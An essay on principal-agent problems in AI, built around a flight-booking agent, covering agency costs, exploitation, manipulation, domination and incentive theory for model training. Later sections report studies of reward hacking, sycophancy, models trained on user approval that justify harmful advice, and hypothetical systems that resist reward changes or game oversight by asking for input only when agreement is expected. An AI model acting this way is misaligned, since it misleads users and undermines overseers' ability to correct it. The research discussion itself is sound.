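# Principal-agent problems in AI: designing systems that strengthen the people who use them and do not exploit them

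## Delegation, hidden action and the parties behind an AI system

A principal-agent problem can arise whenever one person or organization, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who acts on the principal's behalf. Patients delegate to doctors, for example, and shareholders to managers. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does, and may gain from doing it in a way the principal would not choose. People now delegate to AI systems too, which raises the same problem. It is more complicated with AI because the company that trained the system and often a second company that runs it each have their own interests.

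*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) opens with a product OpenAI released in January 2025, an AI agent (software that plans and carries out a task with little supervision) that can book flights by clicking and typing in a web browser. Suppose a traveller asks such an agent for a cheap flight from London to Lisbon on Friday that doesn't leave too early. A few minutes later the traveller gets a confirmation for a £142 flight leaving at 10:40. It does not show which sites the agent opened, how many fares it compared or why it chose this one. The confirmation would look the same whether the ticket was the best on offer, the search stopped at the first page of results, or the company running the service earned a commission from the airline.

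### What the traveller cannot see

The first difficulty is that the principal cannot observe what the agent does after taking on the job, which economists call hidden action. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, adds that the result must also depend on something besides the agent's conduct, since otherwise the principal could infer that conduct from the result. Because fares change, the traveller cannot judge the search by the price alone. A fare of £142 might reflect a careless search on a cheap day or a thorough one on an expensive day.

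With hidden information, by contrast, the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not, and watching the agent may not reveal it. The traveller can see that the AI agent bought a seat on a certain airline but, without having read the other fares and the baggage rules, cannot tell whether that was the right choice. Information can also be hidden before the job starts. Kolt points out that someone choosing an AI agent has little evidence for judging whether a general assistant can handle a specialised task, much as an employer knows less about a candidate's abilities than the candidate does.

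Much of the literature calls hidden action "moral hazard" and hidden information "adverse selection". Both terms come from insurance. A fire policy gives the owner less reason to be careful, and customers often know their own risks better than the insurer does. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, describe a further problem, nonverifiability, in which the principal and agent both know what happened but no court can establish it. A traveller who said "not too early" and got a 6:10 departure may know what went wrong but be unable to prove it.

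### What delegation costs

The economic theory took its modern form in the 1970s. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, described the principal's problem as choosing a fee, given that the agent will respond by doing whatever suits the agent best. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, applied the idea to company managers and divided the cost of delegation into parts. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out what a principal can achieve when the principal can see only the result.

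Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of three items:

- **Monitoring** is what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent. The term is broad and takes in budget limits, pay and operating rules. The traveller monitors by comparing a few fares, by setting a ceiling of £200, or by insisting that the AI agent ask before it pays.
- **Bonding** is what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct, or to ensure compensation if the conduct is bad. Software has no money to put up, so the company behind it has to do this, for instance by promising to refund the difference if the traveller finds the same seat for less.
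- **Residual loss** is the value that still goes missing because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would have been best for the principal.

Suppose the traveller's checking takes £5 worth of time, the refund promise costs the company £1 per booking, and the ticket is £12 worse than the one the traveller would have picked with full knowledge. The agency cost is then £18. Delegating still makes sense if searching alone would have taken £30 worth of the traveller's time. If another £5 worth of checking would reduce the loss by only £3, the traveller does better to accept the loss. Jensen and Meckling measure residual loss after the principal and agent have done all the monitoring and bonding that is worth its cost. Some residual loss is therefore normal and does not show that anybody cheated.

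AI systems make monitoring harder because their fluent output looks competent whether or not it is accurate. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that the burden of checking therefore falls on the user. A traveller who checks an AI system's search by repeating all of it has gained nothing by delegating.

### Two senses of "agent"

In economics and law, an agent is someone who acts for somebody else, but in computer science an agent need not act for anyone. Kolt quotes the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent is "just something that acts". The booking software is an agent in the computer science sense however it behaves, so calling it an "AI agent" does not show that it acts on the traveller's behalf.

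Lawyers use the word "agent" more narrowly than economists do. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of the American common law published in 2006, requires that both sides consent and that the agent submit to the principal's control. By that definition, a company's shareholders and directors are not principal and agent, although Jensen and Meckling treat shareholders and managers as a pure example. Arrow even applies the term to road accidents, calling the careless driver the agent and the injured person the principal, though he concedes that this is an odd use of language. Under the Restatement, a computer program also cannot be a legal agent, though Kolt notes that this rule is qualified by the words "at present". An economist who analyses an AI system as an agent is therefore making no claim about its legal status.

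### Who stands behind the booking

The example so far has included only the traveller and the AI agent, but a real booking involves more parties. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic names three principals: itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. The sellers who want to influence the choice and the people affected by it also matter. The table shows a typical arrangement for the flight.

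| Party | In the flight case | Controls | Sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Training, and the limits on what operators and users can change | Its own tests, and whatever usage data it collects |
| Operator | The travel service built on the model | Standing instructions, the sites and tools within reach, commission deals | Its own instructions and deals, and usually a log of each search |
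| User | The traveller | The request, the spending limit, the choice to approve or to go elsewhere | The conversation and the confirmation |
| Sponsor or seller | An airline | Fares, commission offers, the web pages that the AI agent reads | Its own costs and sales |
| People affected | A travelling companion, or a rival airline that the search skipped | Usually nothing | At most the result |

A user who asks an AI agent to book a flight pays for the ticket, yet has the fewest means of finding out how the agent carried out the order. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, attribute this to the fact that users seldom program or deploy the AI agents they rely on. A user of a closed commercial model can reword a prompt but generally cannot alter the model, while companies with money, data and skilled staff can adapt one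 to their own needs. Stocker and Lehr use the term "shadow principals" for providers, advertisers and others whose aims shape an AI agent's behaviour without the user's knowledge, and they worry that users will go on believing they have exclusive control. An airline can have some influence even without a deal with the operator, because it writes one of the pages that the AI agent reads.

The table also shows that delegation comes in layers. The traveller relies on the travel service, which relies on the developer, so the travel service is an agent to one party and a principal to the other. If anyone profits from a bad booking, it is one of these companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, which seems a safe assumption for a flight booking, where the operator receives the commission.

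Whether the people affected by an AI system count as principals is disputed. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) includes them, on the grounds that the most serious conflicts arise when the people affected by a system are not those who build it or profit from it. That is a good reason to consider them, but the rival airline never delegated anything to the AI agent, and separate terms are useful for failing a person one was supposed to serve and harming a bystander.

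### Disobedience, and obedience to the wrong party

Suppose two travellers each pay £142 when a £95 seat was available at about the same hour. The first traveller's AI agent misread a table of fares and missed the cheaper flight. The operator made nothing from the error and would have preferred a satisfied customer. The second traveller's agent followed the operator's instruction to put a partner airline first. Both travellers see the same confirmation and lose £47, but only the second agent served the operator at the user's expense.

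People often discuss both cases under the heading of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, but the two cases need different remedies. Better training may prevent the misreading of the table. It does not help the second traveller and may make matters worse, because a model that follows instructions more reliably will also favour the partner airline more reliably. Limiting the instructions an operator may give would help that traveller, as would giving users a way to find out about those instructions.

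Most technical work on alignment has dealt with disobedient systems. The trouble is usually that instructions are incomplete, rather than misread, since no one can write down everything they want. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an AI agent that is told to resolve customer complaints quickly and closes them unresolved. Stuart Russell, whom Kolt quotes, says that when people leave something they care about out of an objective, the system will often push it to an extreme value. For example, a system asked for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, with no mention of time, may choose one that requires a night in an airport.

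LaCroix separates three problems that can occur independently: objectives that miss the real goal, gaps in information, and differences among the principals. A system can be accurate and transparent and still serve one group at another's expense. Whether a model is aligned therefore depends on which principal is meant, since it may be well aligned with one and badly aligned with another.

It can be unclear whether a system has a faulty objective or serves one party at another's expense. LaCroix discusses predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur and police forces send officers accordingly. The software learns from arrest records, which measure police activity better than they measure crime. Heavily policed districts produce more arrests, so the software forecasts more crime there and the police send more officers, which leads to still more arrests. This could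 be a faulty objective that fails the police along with everyone else, or the system could be serving the police well enough and the residents badly. A rough test is whether the party in charge would correct the system if it knew how it worked. If the police would correct the forecasts, the system is failing to do what they want. If they would not, more accurate software is unlikely to solve the residents' problem.

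### Why it usually takes both a conflict and a gap

A conflict of interest, in which someone bound to serve another stands to gain by serving them badly, need not cause harm. Suppose the operator earns £15 whenever it sells a seat on the partner airline, but the traveller can see the commission, the fares and every step of the search, and can withhold payment for a bad choice. The operator would then gain nothing by steering the traveller to the more expensive flight. More generally, Laffont and Martimort state that if the agent has different aims but no private information, the principal can offer a contract that completely controls the agent's conduct. Holmstrom calls this a forcing contract because it penalises any departure from the agreed action.

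The argument assumes that the principal can act on what they see. Laffont and Martimort explicitly assume a court that enforces contracts. A traveller who can see the commission still pays it if every other travel service takes the same one.

An information gap can exist without a conflict of interest. The AI agent may have read four hundred fares and the traveller none, but if everyone involved does best when the traveller gets the best flight, nobody has a reason to hide or distort anything. Laffont and Martimort point to an earlier body of work, the theory of teams, which studies how people who know different things but share a single goal can get the right information to the right person. Incentives are not part of that problem. As LaCroix rightly insists, an agent with the same aims as the principal may still act wrongly out of ignorance. The AI agent may not know, for example, that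 the traveller cannot manage a tight connection. But it could find out by asking before it books, and no party would gain by leaving the question unasked.

Easy remedies fail when the operator gains by steering and the traveller cannot tell steering from a Friday when prices are high, because nobody can penalise steering they cannot detect. Holmstrom gives the example of a repairman whose effort determines how long, on average, a machine runs before it breaks down. If the owner can observe the effort, the best arrangement calls for one unit of it. If the owner sees only how long the machine ran, the best available contract gets half a unit, and a combined measure of the two parties' welfare falls by a quarter, from 3/4 to 9/16, even though both act sensibly.

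This loss usually occurs, but it can be avoided. Holmstrom notes that it can disappear when the agent is indifferent to risk, because the agent can then take on the whole gain or loss from the work. Ross identifies fee arrangements that give the principal and agent the same attitude to risky results, so the agent chooses the action the principal most wants.

In Holmstrom's model, any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both the principal and the agent better off if the contract uses it. Even a partial list of the fares that the AI agent compared would help the traveller, if the operator could lose something over a bad list.

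## What it means to be exploited, manipulated or controlled through AI

In the earlier example, one AI agent misread a table of fares and another favoured the operator's partner airline, and each cost its traveller £47. The size of a loss therefore does not show whether anyone wronged the person who bears it. Philosophers distinguish between exploitation, manipulation and control, though people who feel wronged by an AI system tend to use the words interchangeably. The distinctions matter in practice because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

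### Exploitation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. The exploiter uses another person's vulnerability for gain. The term usually implies a wrong, although a chess player can exploit an opponent's weak defence without doing anything wrong.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer drew attention to cases in which people gain from a deal that exploits them. Suppose a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. Both sides gain from the sale, since the hiker would rather lose $1,000 than die. Yet the seller seems to have exploited the hiker, because the hiker is worse off than with a fair sale. Similarly, suppose an AI agent saves a traveller £30 worth of searching but, because of a commission deal, books a seat that costs £20 more than an equally good one. The traveller is £10 better off than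 without the agent, but £20 worse off than with an honest one.

A fair price is hard to define. Wertheimer proposes the price that the goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, without unequal information or undue pressure. John Locke took a similar view in 1661. He thought a merchant could charge the going rate in a town close to famine, but could not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100. Requiring an equal split of the gains would not work, because if the hiker values survival at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9% of the total gain from the sale and would count as exploiting the seller.

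Critics of Wertheimer point out that an information advantage is not always unfair, since professors are paid for knowing more than their students. A reasonable reply is that fairness depends on where the advantage comes from and how large it is. An operator may fairly charge for having read four hundred fares, because that is the service the traveller wants. It is harder to defend profits from a ranking that the traveller wrongly believes is impartial.

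A more basic objection is that a deal that benefits both sides cannot be seriously wrong. Few people blame someone who stays at home after a hurricane, so it seems odd to blame someone who drives to the disaster area to sell generators at inflated prices to willing buyers. Philosophers call this the non-worseness claim: if a person has a right not to deal at all, then a voluntary deal that benefits both sides and hurts nobody else cannot be worse than no deal. Most writers on exploitation doubt this claim, and in any case it has less force against an AI operator, who, unlike the generator seller, has offered to act on the user's behalf.

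Exploitation requires a gain, so nobody exploited the traveller whose AI agent misread the fares. Philosophers disagree about whether it also requires a guilty mind. Benjamin Ferguson argues for a weak version of this condition, in which the exploiter believes, or should have believed, that the gain wrongs the other party. Without this condition, he argues, nearly every transaction would count as exploitation, because few prices are exactly fair and often neither side knows who is gaining too much. An operator that holds both the search logs and the commission statements would find it hard to claim ignorance. The software gains nothing from a bad booking, so any exploiter is a company that profits from it.

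### Manipulation

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's judgement. It differs from both giving someone reasons and forcing them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) finds problems with every attempt to define it more exactly. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence. Their definition covers a ranking that an airline secretly paid for, but not nagging or guilt trips, which are easy to notice. A definition that included all non-rational influence would also cover graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

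Several recent accounts focus instead on how the influence affects a person's thinking. Robert Noggle holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which may be a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or a choice against one's better judgement. His account covers trickery and may also cover pressure, though it is unclear whether pressure always works through weakness of will. Others, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, think no strict definition of manipulation is possible.

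Manipulation need not harm anyone. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend plays on her guilt to keep her to her decision. She benefits, and the friend may have been right to do it, but honest persuasion would have been better.

Some influence is unavoidable. An AI agent has to list one fare first, just as a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. This is a common defence of steering, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A man on a crowded subway train is bound to bump into people, but that does not excuse him for deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for the interview.

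Many definitions of manipulation require the manipulator to have certain intentions, which makes it unclear whether software can manipulate. Suppose a travel service uses a program that tests different messages and keeps the one that sells the most tickets. The program settles on "Only two seats left at this price" and shows it whether or not it is true. The buyers have the same complaint as they would against a dishonest salesman, but a definition that requires intent might not count this as manipulation, because nobody at the company chose to mislead anyone.

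Some researchers look for a property of software that could stand in for intention. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) discusses a definition inspired by criminal law, under which a system intends a result if:

- it had alternatives;
- it can observe when the result occurs;
- it foresees that its action will cause the result;
- the result is beneficial for the system.

Some of these conditions are hard to check without access to the system's objective. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing an intention to the system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. This is harder when a system acts in ways its designers did not plan.

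Michael Klenk's account avoids much of this difficulty. He thinks that manipulators use whatever works, and are indifferent to whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) notes that this test can be applied without referring to intentions, by considering the function of the chosen means. The ticket program selected its message because it sold tickets, and would have kept it whether it was true or false, so the program manipulates. A true message selected in the same way would also count as manipulative, which is awkward for the account. A defender of Klenk could accept this, because the program would drop the true message as soon as a false one sold better. His account seems the most practical for AI systems, since a company can find out whether accuracy played any part in how it selected a system's behaviour.

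### Domination

A person can be under somebody's control even if nothing has yet happened to them. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds a slave who learns to read the master's moods to stay out of trouble. This slave's life improves, but it would be strange to call them freer. Pettit, in Persuasion, mentions a complaint from the 1760s, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act but declared that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished.

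Power over someone is not domination if that person controls it. In another of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her the key tonight, but only on terms she set. A traveller makes a similar arrangement with an AI agent by setting a £200 spending limit that takes a day to lift.

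One objection is that Pettit has only redescribed the risk of interference, and that a sufficiently kind master poses hardly any such risk. His followers reply that the slave's safety then depends on the master's character, when it should depend on limits to the master's power.

Others object that domination in this sense is everywhere. A strong neighbour could overpower a weak one, and a persuasive friend could talk a gullible one out of their savings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes several replies. One is to count only what a party can do without risking a penalty, which excludes the neighbour if the police would step in. Frank Lovett's early work also considered how hard it is to leave, since someone who can easily find an equally good alternative depends little on the current one. Both replies help only partly with AI services, because users who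 cannot detect that a service is steering them will not complain about it or leave because of it.

Pettit holds that only someone with a will of their own, or an organised group, can dominate others. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram conclude that algorithms cannot, and that algorithmic government could even reduce domination by removing officials' discretion, moods and biases. But they require that the people behind an algorithm be answerable to those it affects, since otherwise it may just carry out its creators' will. Hamilton argues that the companies behind social media and advertising algorithms are not answerable in this way. He gives the example of a man shopping for an engagement ring who browses in private mode so that advertisements on other devices will not spoil the surprise. The advertisements never appear, but the man has still adapted his behaviour to a system he has little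 power over.

### Conflict of interest

An operator has a conflict of interest when its own interests could influence how it treats users, even if it causes no harm, acts fairly and has no bad intentions. A conflict of interest concerns the operator's motives, while domination concerns its power over users. An operator may have a strong motive to steer users but no opportunity, or the opportunity but no motive.

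Not every business that gains from a customer's choice has a conflict of interest. A shoe shop gains by selling the more expensive pair, but it does not claim to choose on the customer's behalf, and customers treat its advice accordingly. By contrast, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) observe in *AI loyalty* that AI assistants generally appear to work for the user's convenience and benefit, although one may favour a particular vendor without disclosing it.

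Another objection is that disclosure is enough. Aguirre and colleagues expect companies to hide their disclosures in long terms of use or, where the law forbids that, to issue so many that people dismiss them. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) gives disclosure a larger role. It suggests that a conflict needs disclosing if a reasonable person would consider the AI agent compromised by its ownership, financial interests or political incentives. For example, a platform funded by payday lenders would have to disclose that funding to a user who asks about small-business loans.

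### Five test cases

The table applies the four notions to five cases.

| Case | Exploitation | Manipulation | Domination | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A labelled advertisement | No, if the price is fair | Depends on the advertisement | No, if the user can ignore it | Yes, but disclosed |
| An unlabelled but good recommendation that earns a commission | No, if the user pays no more | Disputed | Slight | Yes, and hidden |
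| An assistant that talks a user out of a bad purchase | No | Depends on the method | No, if the user has the last word | No, if nobody gains |
| A free service paid for with personal data | Possibly | Not from collecting data alone | Depends on the cost of leaving | Yes |
| A faithful assistant whose owner could change its loyalties overnight | No | No | Yes | Only if the owner would gain |

Users can see from a label that somebody paid for an advertisement, but the advertisement can still manipulate them. Critics of advertising mostly object to advertisements that give no information. Some cigarette advertisements, for example, linked the vitality of the Marlboro man to a product that causes lung cancer, and a label would not have changed how they worked.

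Suppose an AI agent recommends a hotel that the user would have chosen with full knowledge, at the usual price, and the hotel pays the operator a 10% commission. The user has lost nothing, so this is not exploitation. Those who define manipulation by hidden intentions could still object, because the user believes the advice is disinterested. Those who ask whether the user was given good reasons may see no problem, because the hotel is good. On Klenk's account, it matters whether the agent would have recommended a worse hotel for the same commission, because then the user got good advice only by luck. There is also a slight element of domination, because Pettit's idea of freedom requires that no one have the power to hide a person's options or remove them.

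In the third case, a user wants to buy a £400 non-refundable ticket for a trip that may not happen. An assistant that points out the refund terms gives the user a reason not to buy. If it invents a story about the airline's safety record, it manipulates the user, even though the user saves £400 either way. Erickson wants assistants to warn people of risks and mostly leave the decision to them, refusing only egregious requests such as illegal ones. An assistant that blocked the purchase for the user's own good would exercise power that the user, unlike Andrea, never agreed to.

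The free service, like the sale of water in the desert, may benefit both sides. Wertheimer's test is whether users would accept the same terms if they understood them and had alternatives. Aguirre and colleagues argue that most people ignore the terms of use, and that companies often actively obscure how they make money from data. This supports a charge of exploitation but doesn't prove it, because well-informed users might still accept the terms. The conflict of interest is clearer, since the company gains by collecting more data whether or not that helps the user. If it used the data to find out when a user's resistance was low, it would also be manipulating them.

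In the fifth case, the assistant gives good advice and nobody profits unfairly, but the owner could retrain it at any time. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) considers this power over AI companions, chatbots that people use for company. People can confront a friend who misuses what they confided, but users of an AI companion depend on a provider that is outside the conversation and does not have to answer to them within it. Any software company can change its product, but a companion that someone has confided in for months is much harder to replace than a flight-booking assistant.

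### What it means to strengthen a participant

A system could avoid all four problems and still do little for the people who use it. An AI system strengthens a participant (a user or anyone else it affects) if it makes them better off by their own standards and more able to act, and if they can still leave or contest what it does.

An improvement "by their own lights" is an improvement according to the participant's own values, but an assistant may have shaped those values. Some philosophers therefore appeal to what people have reason to value, but this invites others to overrule them. Isaiah Berlin worried that people would be coerced in this way in the name of their "real" interests. A workable compromise is to accept people's own judgement unless someone has manipulated it.

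People's ability to act depends on their skills and options, which some AI researchers try to measure formally. Aguirre and colleagues hope that assistants will help people develop their skills, but acknowledge the worry that relying too much on assistants could make people less capable. The ability to leave or contest is close to what Pettit calls "antipower", which Hamilton describes as reciprocal power over the people or institutions that govern one's life.

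People who use an AI system can be better off, more capable or free to leave without being all three. A traveller whose AI agent has booked every trip well for five years may be better off and free to leave, but no longer know how to compare fares. Someone whose excellent assistant stores all their records in a format no other service can read is better off and more capable, but has trouble leaving. An investment app may let its users make trades they could not make before, and close their accounts at any time, while most of them lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary community with publicly known and properly controlled rules for the tiniest details of life. Its members would be largely free from domination but have hardly any choices.

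Losing one of the three can also weaken another. The traveller who can no longer compare fares may still have the right to cancel the service, but would find it harder to manage without it or to judge whether a competitor was better.

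## How far incentive theory applies to an AI system that is not paid

Economists usually deal with an unreliable agent by changing what the agent earns. The companies behind an AI system respond to money like other businesses, so incentive theory applies to them with little change. The model is not paid, and a bonus for a good booking would go to the operator, so it is less obvious what the theory can explain about the model's behaviour.

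An agent who shares the principal's objective needs no performance pay, as Holmstrom and Milgrom note in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) treats AI as close to this case. In its model, a company can leave a decision to an employee, whom it must motivate to study the options, or to an AI system whose choices fit the company's aims better. A company that wants the employee to make an effort may invest less in making the AI reliable, presumably because people study the options less when they expect a machine to decide.

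Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* why it is hard to give an AI system the same objective as its designer. The designer sets the system's goal by specifying a reward, but that reward may differ from what the designer wants. Once training has started, the system may do well by its reward at people's expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such a system "weakly strategic" and reserve "strongly strategic" for a hypothetical system that could manipulate people or resist changes to its reward. Even a weakly strategic system creates something like a conflict of interest, although it is not paid.

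### Training, testing and choosing a model

The nearest thing to pay is the reward used in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses according to several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely. This resembles a piece rate, except that training changes the model's dispositions, so the habit remains when the rewards stop. A salesperson who pushes extended warranties for a commission, by contrast, can stop when the commission ends. If a finished model recommends an expensive flight, the useful question is therefore which behaviour earned high scores in training, since it makes little sense to ask what the model gains.

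In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom approved of harmful advice. When the researchers later had the models write out their reasoning, which the training had not involved, the models nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user and seldom mentioned gaining approval. This reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but it differs from that of a salesperson on commission, who normally knows why they recommend a warranty.

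Models can also respond to payoffs they are only told about. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this with a two-player game in which each player faces a hidden hazard that only the other can look up. A player can earn 0.35 points by answering its own question, or it can give up those points and spend a fee to look up its partner's hazard, which earns it a share of the one point the team gets for success. With a fee of 0.10 points, the player gains more by helping only if its share exceeds 45%. Below that, helping still benefits the team but leaves the helper with fewer points than answering its own question would.

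Malenfant scripted the partner's moves and varied the fee and the share. On average, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra switched to helping within one to three percentage points of the predicted share. Nemotron helped in none of 405 decisions just below the threshold and in 404 of 405 just above it. Anthropic's Fable 5, however, helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping did not pay, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Opus helped in 46.3% of those cases.

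Incentive theory can therefore predict an unpaid model's behaviour quite precisely, provided the model treats the stated payoff as its objective. Employers can assume that most people prefer more pay to less, but anyone deploying a model has to test whether the payoff affects its behaviour at all, and a result from one setting may not hold in another. In the full game, without a scripted partner, Fable 5 looked up the hazard in only 5.6% of cases once the fee reached 0.15, and its team never succeeded. These limits matter for systems in which one AI agent supervises others. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) analyses such systems with the same theory.

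Evaluating a model corresponds to monitoring an employee. The developer has an advantage over an employer, because it can test a model on ten thousand bookings before anyone relies on it. But an employer who catches a clerk skipping steps can dock the clerk's pay, and a developer can't do that to an unpaid model. A bad test result helps only if the developer retrains the model or doesn't release it. The tests also cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

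Choosing which model to release, or which to build a product on, is like hiring. Employers look for signals that a poor candidate would find hard to fake, such as a difficult degree. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a very advanced system's willingness to ask for human input could be a similar signal, since a badly aligned system loses more, by its own measure, when it is corrected. They also note that a system could defeat this test by asking only where it expects people to agree with it.

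The comparison with hiring also fails because a travel service can use the same model at every desk, so a careless model affects all its customers, not just one clerk's. A manager can judge a human clerk by comparing them with the others. If only one clerk misses the cheap fares, the market is not the cause. Comparing copies of the same model is less informative because they tend to miss the same fares, so a useful second opinion has to come from a different model.

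### A reward function as an incomplete contract

A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that almost no real contract does this. Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. This seemingly complete agreement does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

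Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour in training, is incomplete for much the same reasons as a contract. Designers cannot foresee every situation, and dealing with the ones they do foresee takes time and money. Engineers may leave out goals they do not yet know how to train, much as the parties to a contract may leave out facts that a court could not verify. Both groups sometimes leave a gap on purpose, expecting to fill it when they know more. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the boat went round in circles collecting points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

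Human contracts work even when they leave things out, because courts and shared norms in effect add the missing terms. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. When somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward covers only boxes. A person doing the same job under a contract that mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. They know that they might have to pay for it, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and they would probably feel ashamed.

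A designer could penalize broken vases, but that would not solve the general problem. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, speed may matter more than the vase, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that AI systems need to learn to recognize a community's norms, whatever those are, and to count a likely violation against an action.

Knowing what a task implicitly requires and giving that knowledge enough weight are separate abilities, and progress on them has been uneven. Today's language models can easily explain why a mover should avoid a vase, but giving that knowledge enough weight is harder. When OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, the company's published rules for its models, which are comparable to a contract, already discouraged sycophancy, but the rewards favoured it.

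Courts cannot make up for what a reward leaves out as they do for a human mover's contract, because a fine would fall on a company and not on the model. A fine may be enough if the company responds by changing the training. A developer can revise a reward more easily than an employer can revise a contract, since today's models do not have to agree to the new terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that a strongly strategic system might have to be "bought out". But only the developer can revise the reward, not the user.

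### When the principal can measure only part of the work

Some gaps in measurement do more harm than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom study an agent who has several tasks when the principal can measure only some of them. Their best-known example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to teach what is on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

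Suppose each extra unit of basic skills is worth B₁ and each extra unit of thinking skills, which nobody can measure, is worth B₂. Suppose also that a teacher drops s units of work on thinking skills for every unit added to basic skills. If the teacher is indifferent to risk, the best bonus per unit of basic skills is

bonus = B₁ − s × B₂

If B₁ is £10, B₂ is £12 and s is one half, the best bonus is £4, although the skill is worth £10. If s were 1, the best bonus would be −£2, so the school should not reward test scores. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, s is negative and the bonus should exceed £10. The formula assumes that teachers do some work on thinking skills without a bonus, which Holmstrom and Milgrom consider realistic.

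In a more extreme case, any bonus is a mistake. Homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that a builder divides attention between speed, which the homeowner can measure, and care, which the homeowner cannot. They assume that the builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and does not mind how that work is divided, and that a job done without any care is worthless. With a fixed fee, the builder will divide attention as the homeowner asks. With even a small bonus for speed, the builder does best by attending only to speed, and the job is worth nothing. Commercial construction contracts often include such bonuses, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to commercial buyers' ability to specify and check quality.

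They suggest remedies other than weaker bonuses. A principal can give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, or restrict what the agent does instead of paying for good conduct. A spending limit on an AI agent is such a restriction.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that when designers can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for letting other drivers merge, they may do better to reward speed less than they could. The comparison with human workers is imperfect, because a teacher on a fixed wage still wants students to think. A model will do well on an unrewarded quality only if some other part of its training has given it the habit, so weakening a reward helps only when the model already has good habits that a stronger reward would undermine.

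Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the argument into a formal model of AI training. They assume that the evaluation covers only some qualities of the output, and that the AI's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on what the designer really values. If the two influences are equally strong, a quality that the evaluation misses gets half the weight it deserves. Under the same assumption, if the evaluation gives user satisfaction 1.6 times its proper weight and accuracy only 0.6 times, the AI gives satisfaction 1.3 times its proper weight and accuracy 0.8 times, which results in sycophancy. Developers could in principle calculate these distortions before release, because they can inspect their own reward models, whereas an employer seldom knows exactly how a bonus scheme will affect each part of a job.

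Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI agents get more tools. Each tool can go wrong on its own, and any two can go wrong when used together. If every pair matters, a developer has 15 things to check with 5 tools and 210 with 20. A developer that can run two checks per tool covers two thirds of them with 5 tools and 19% with 20.

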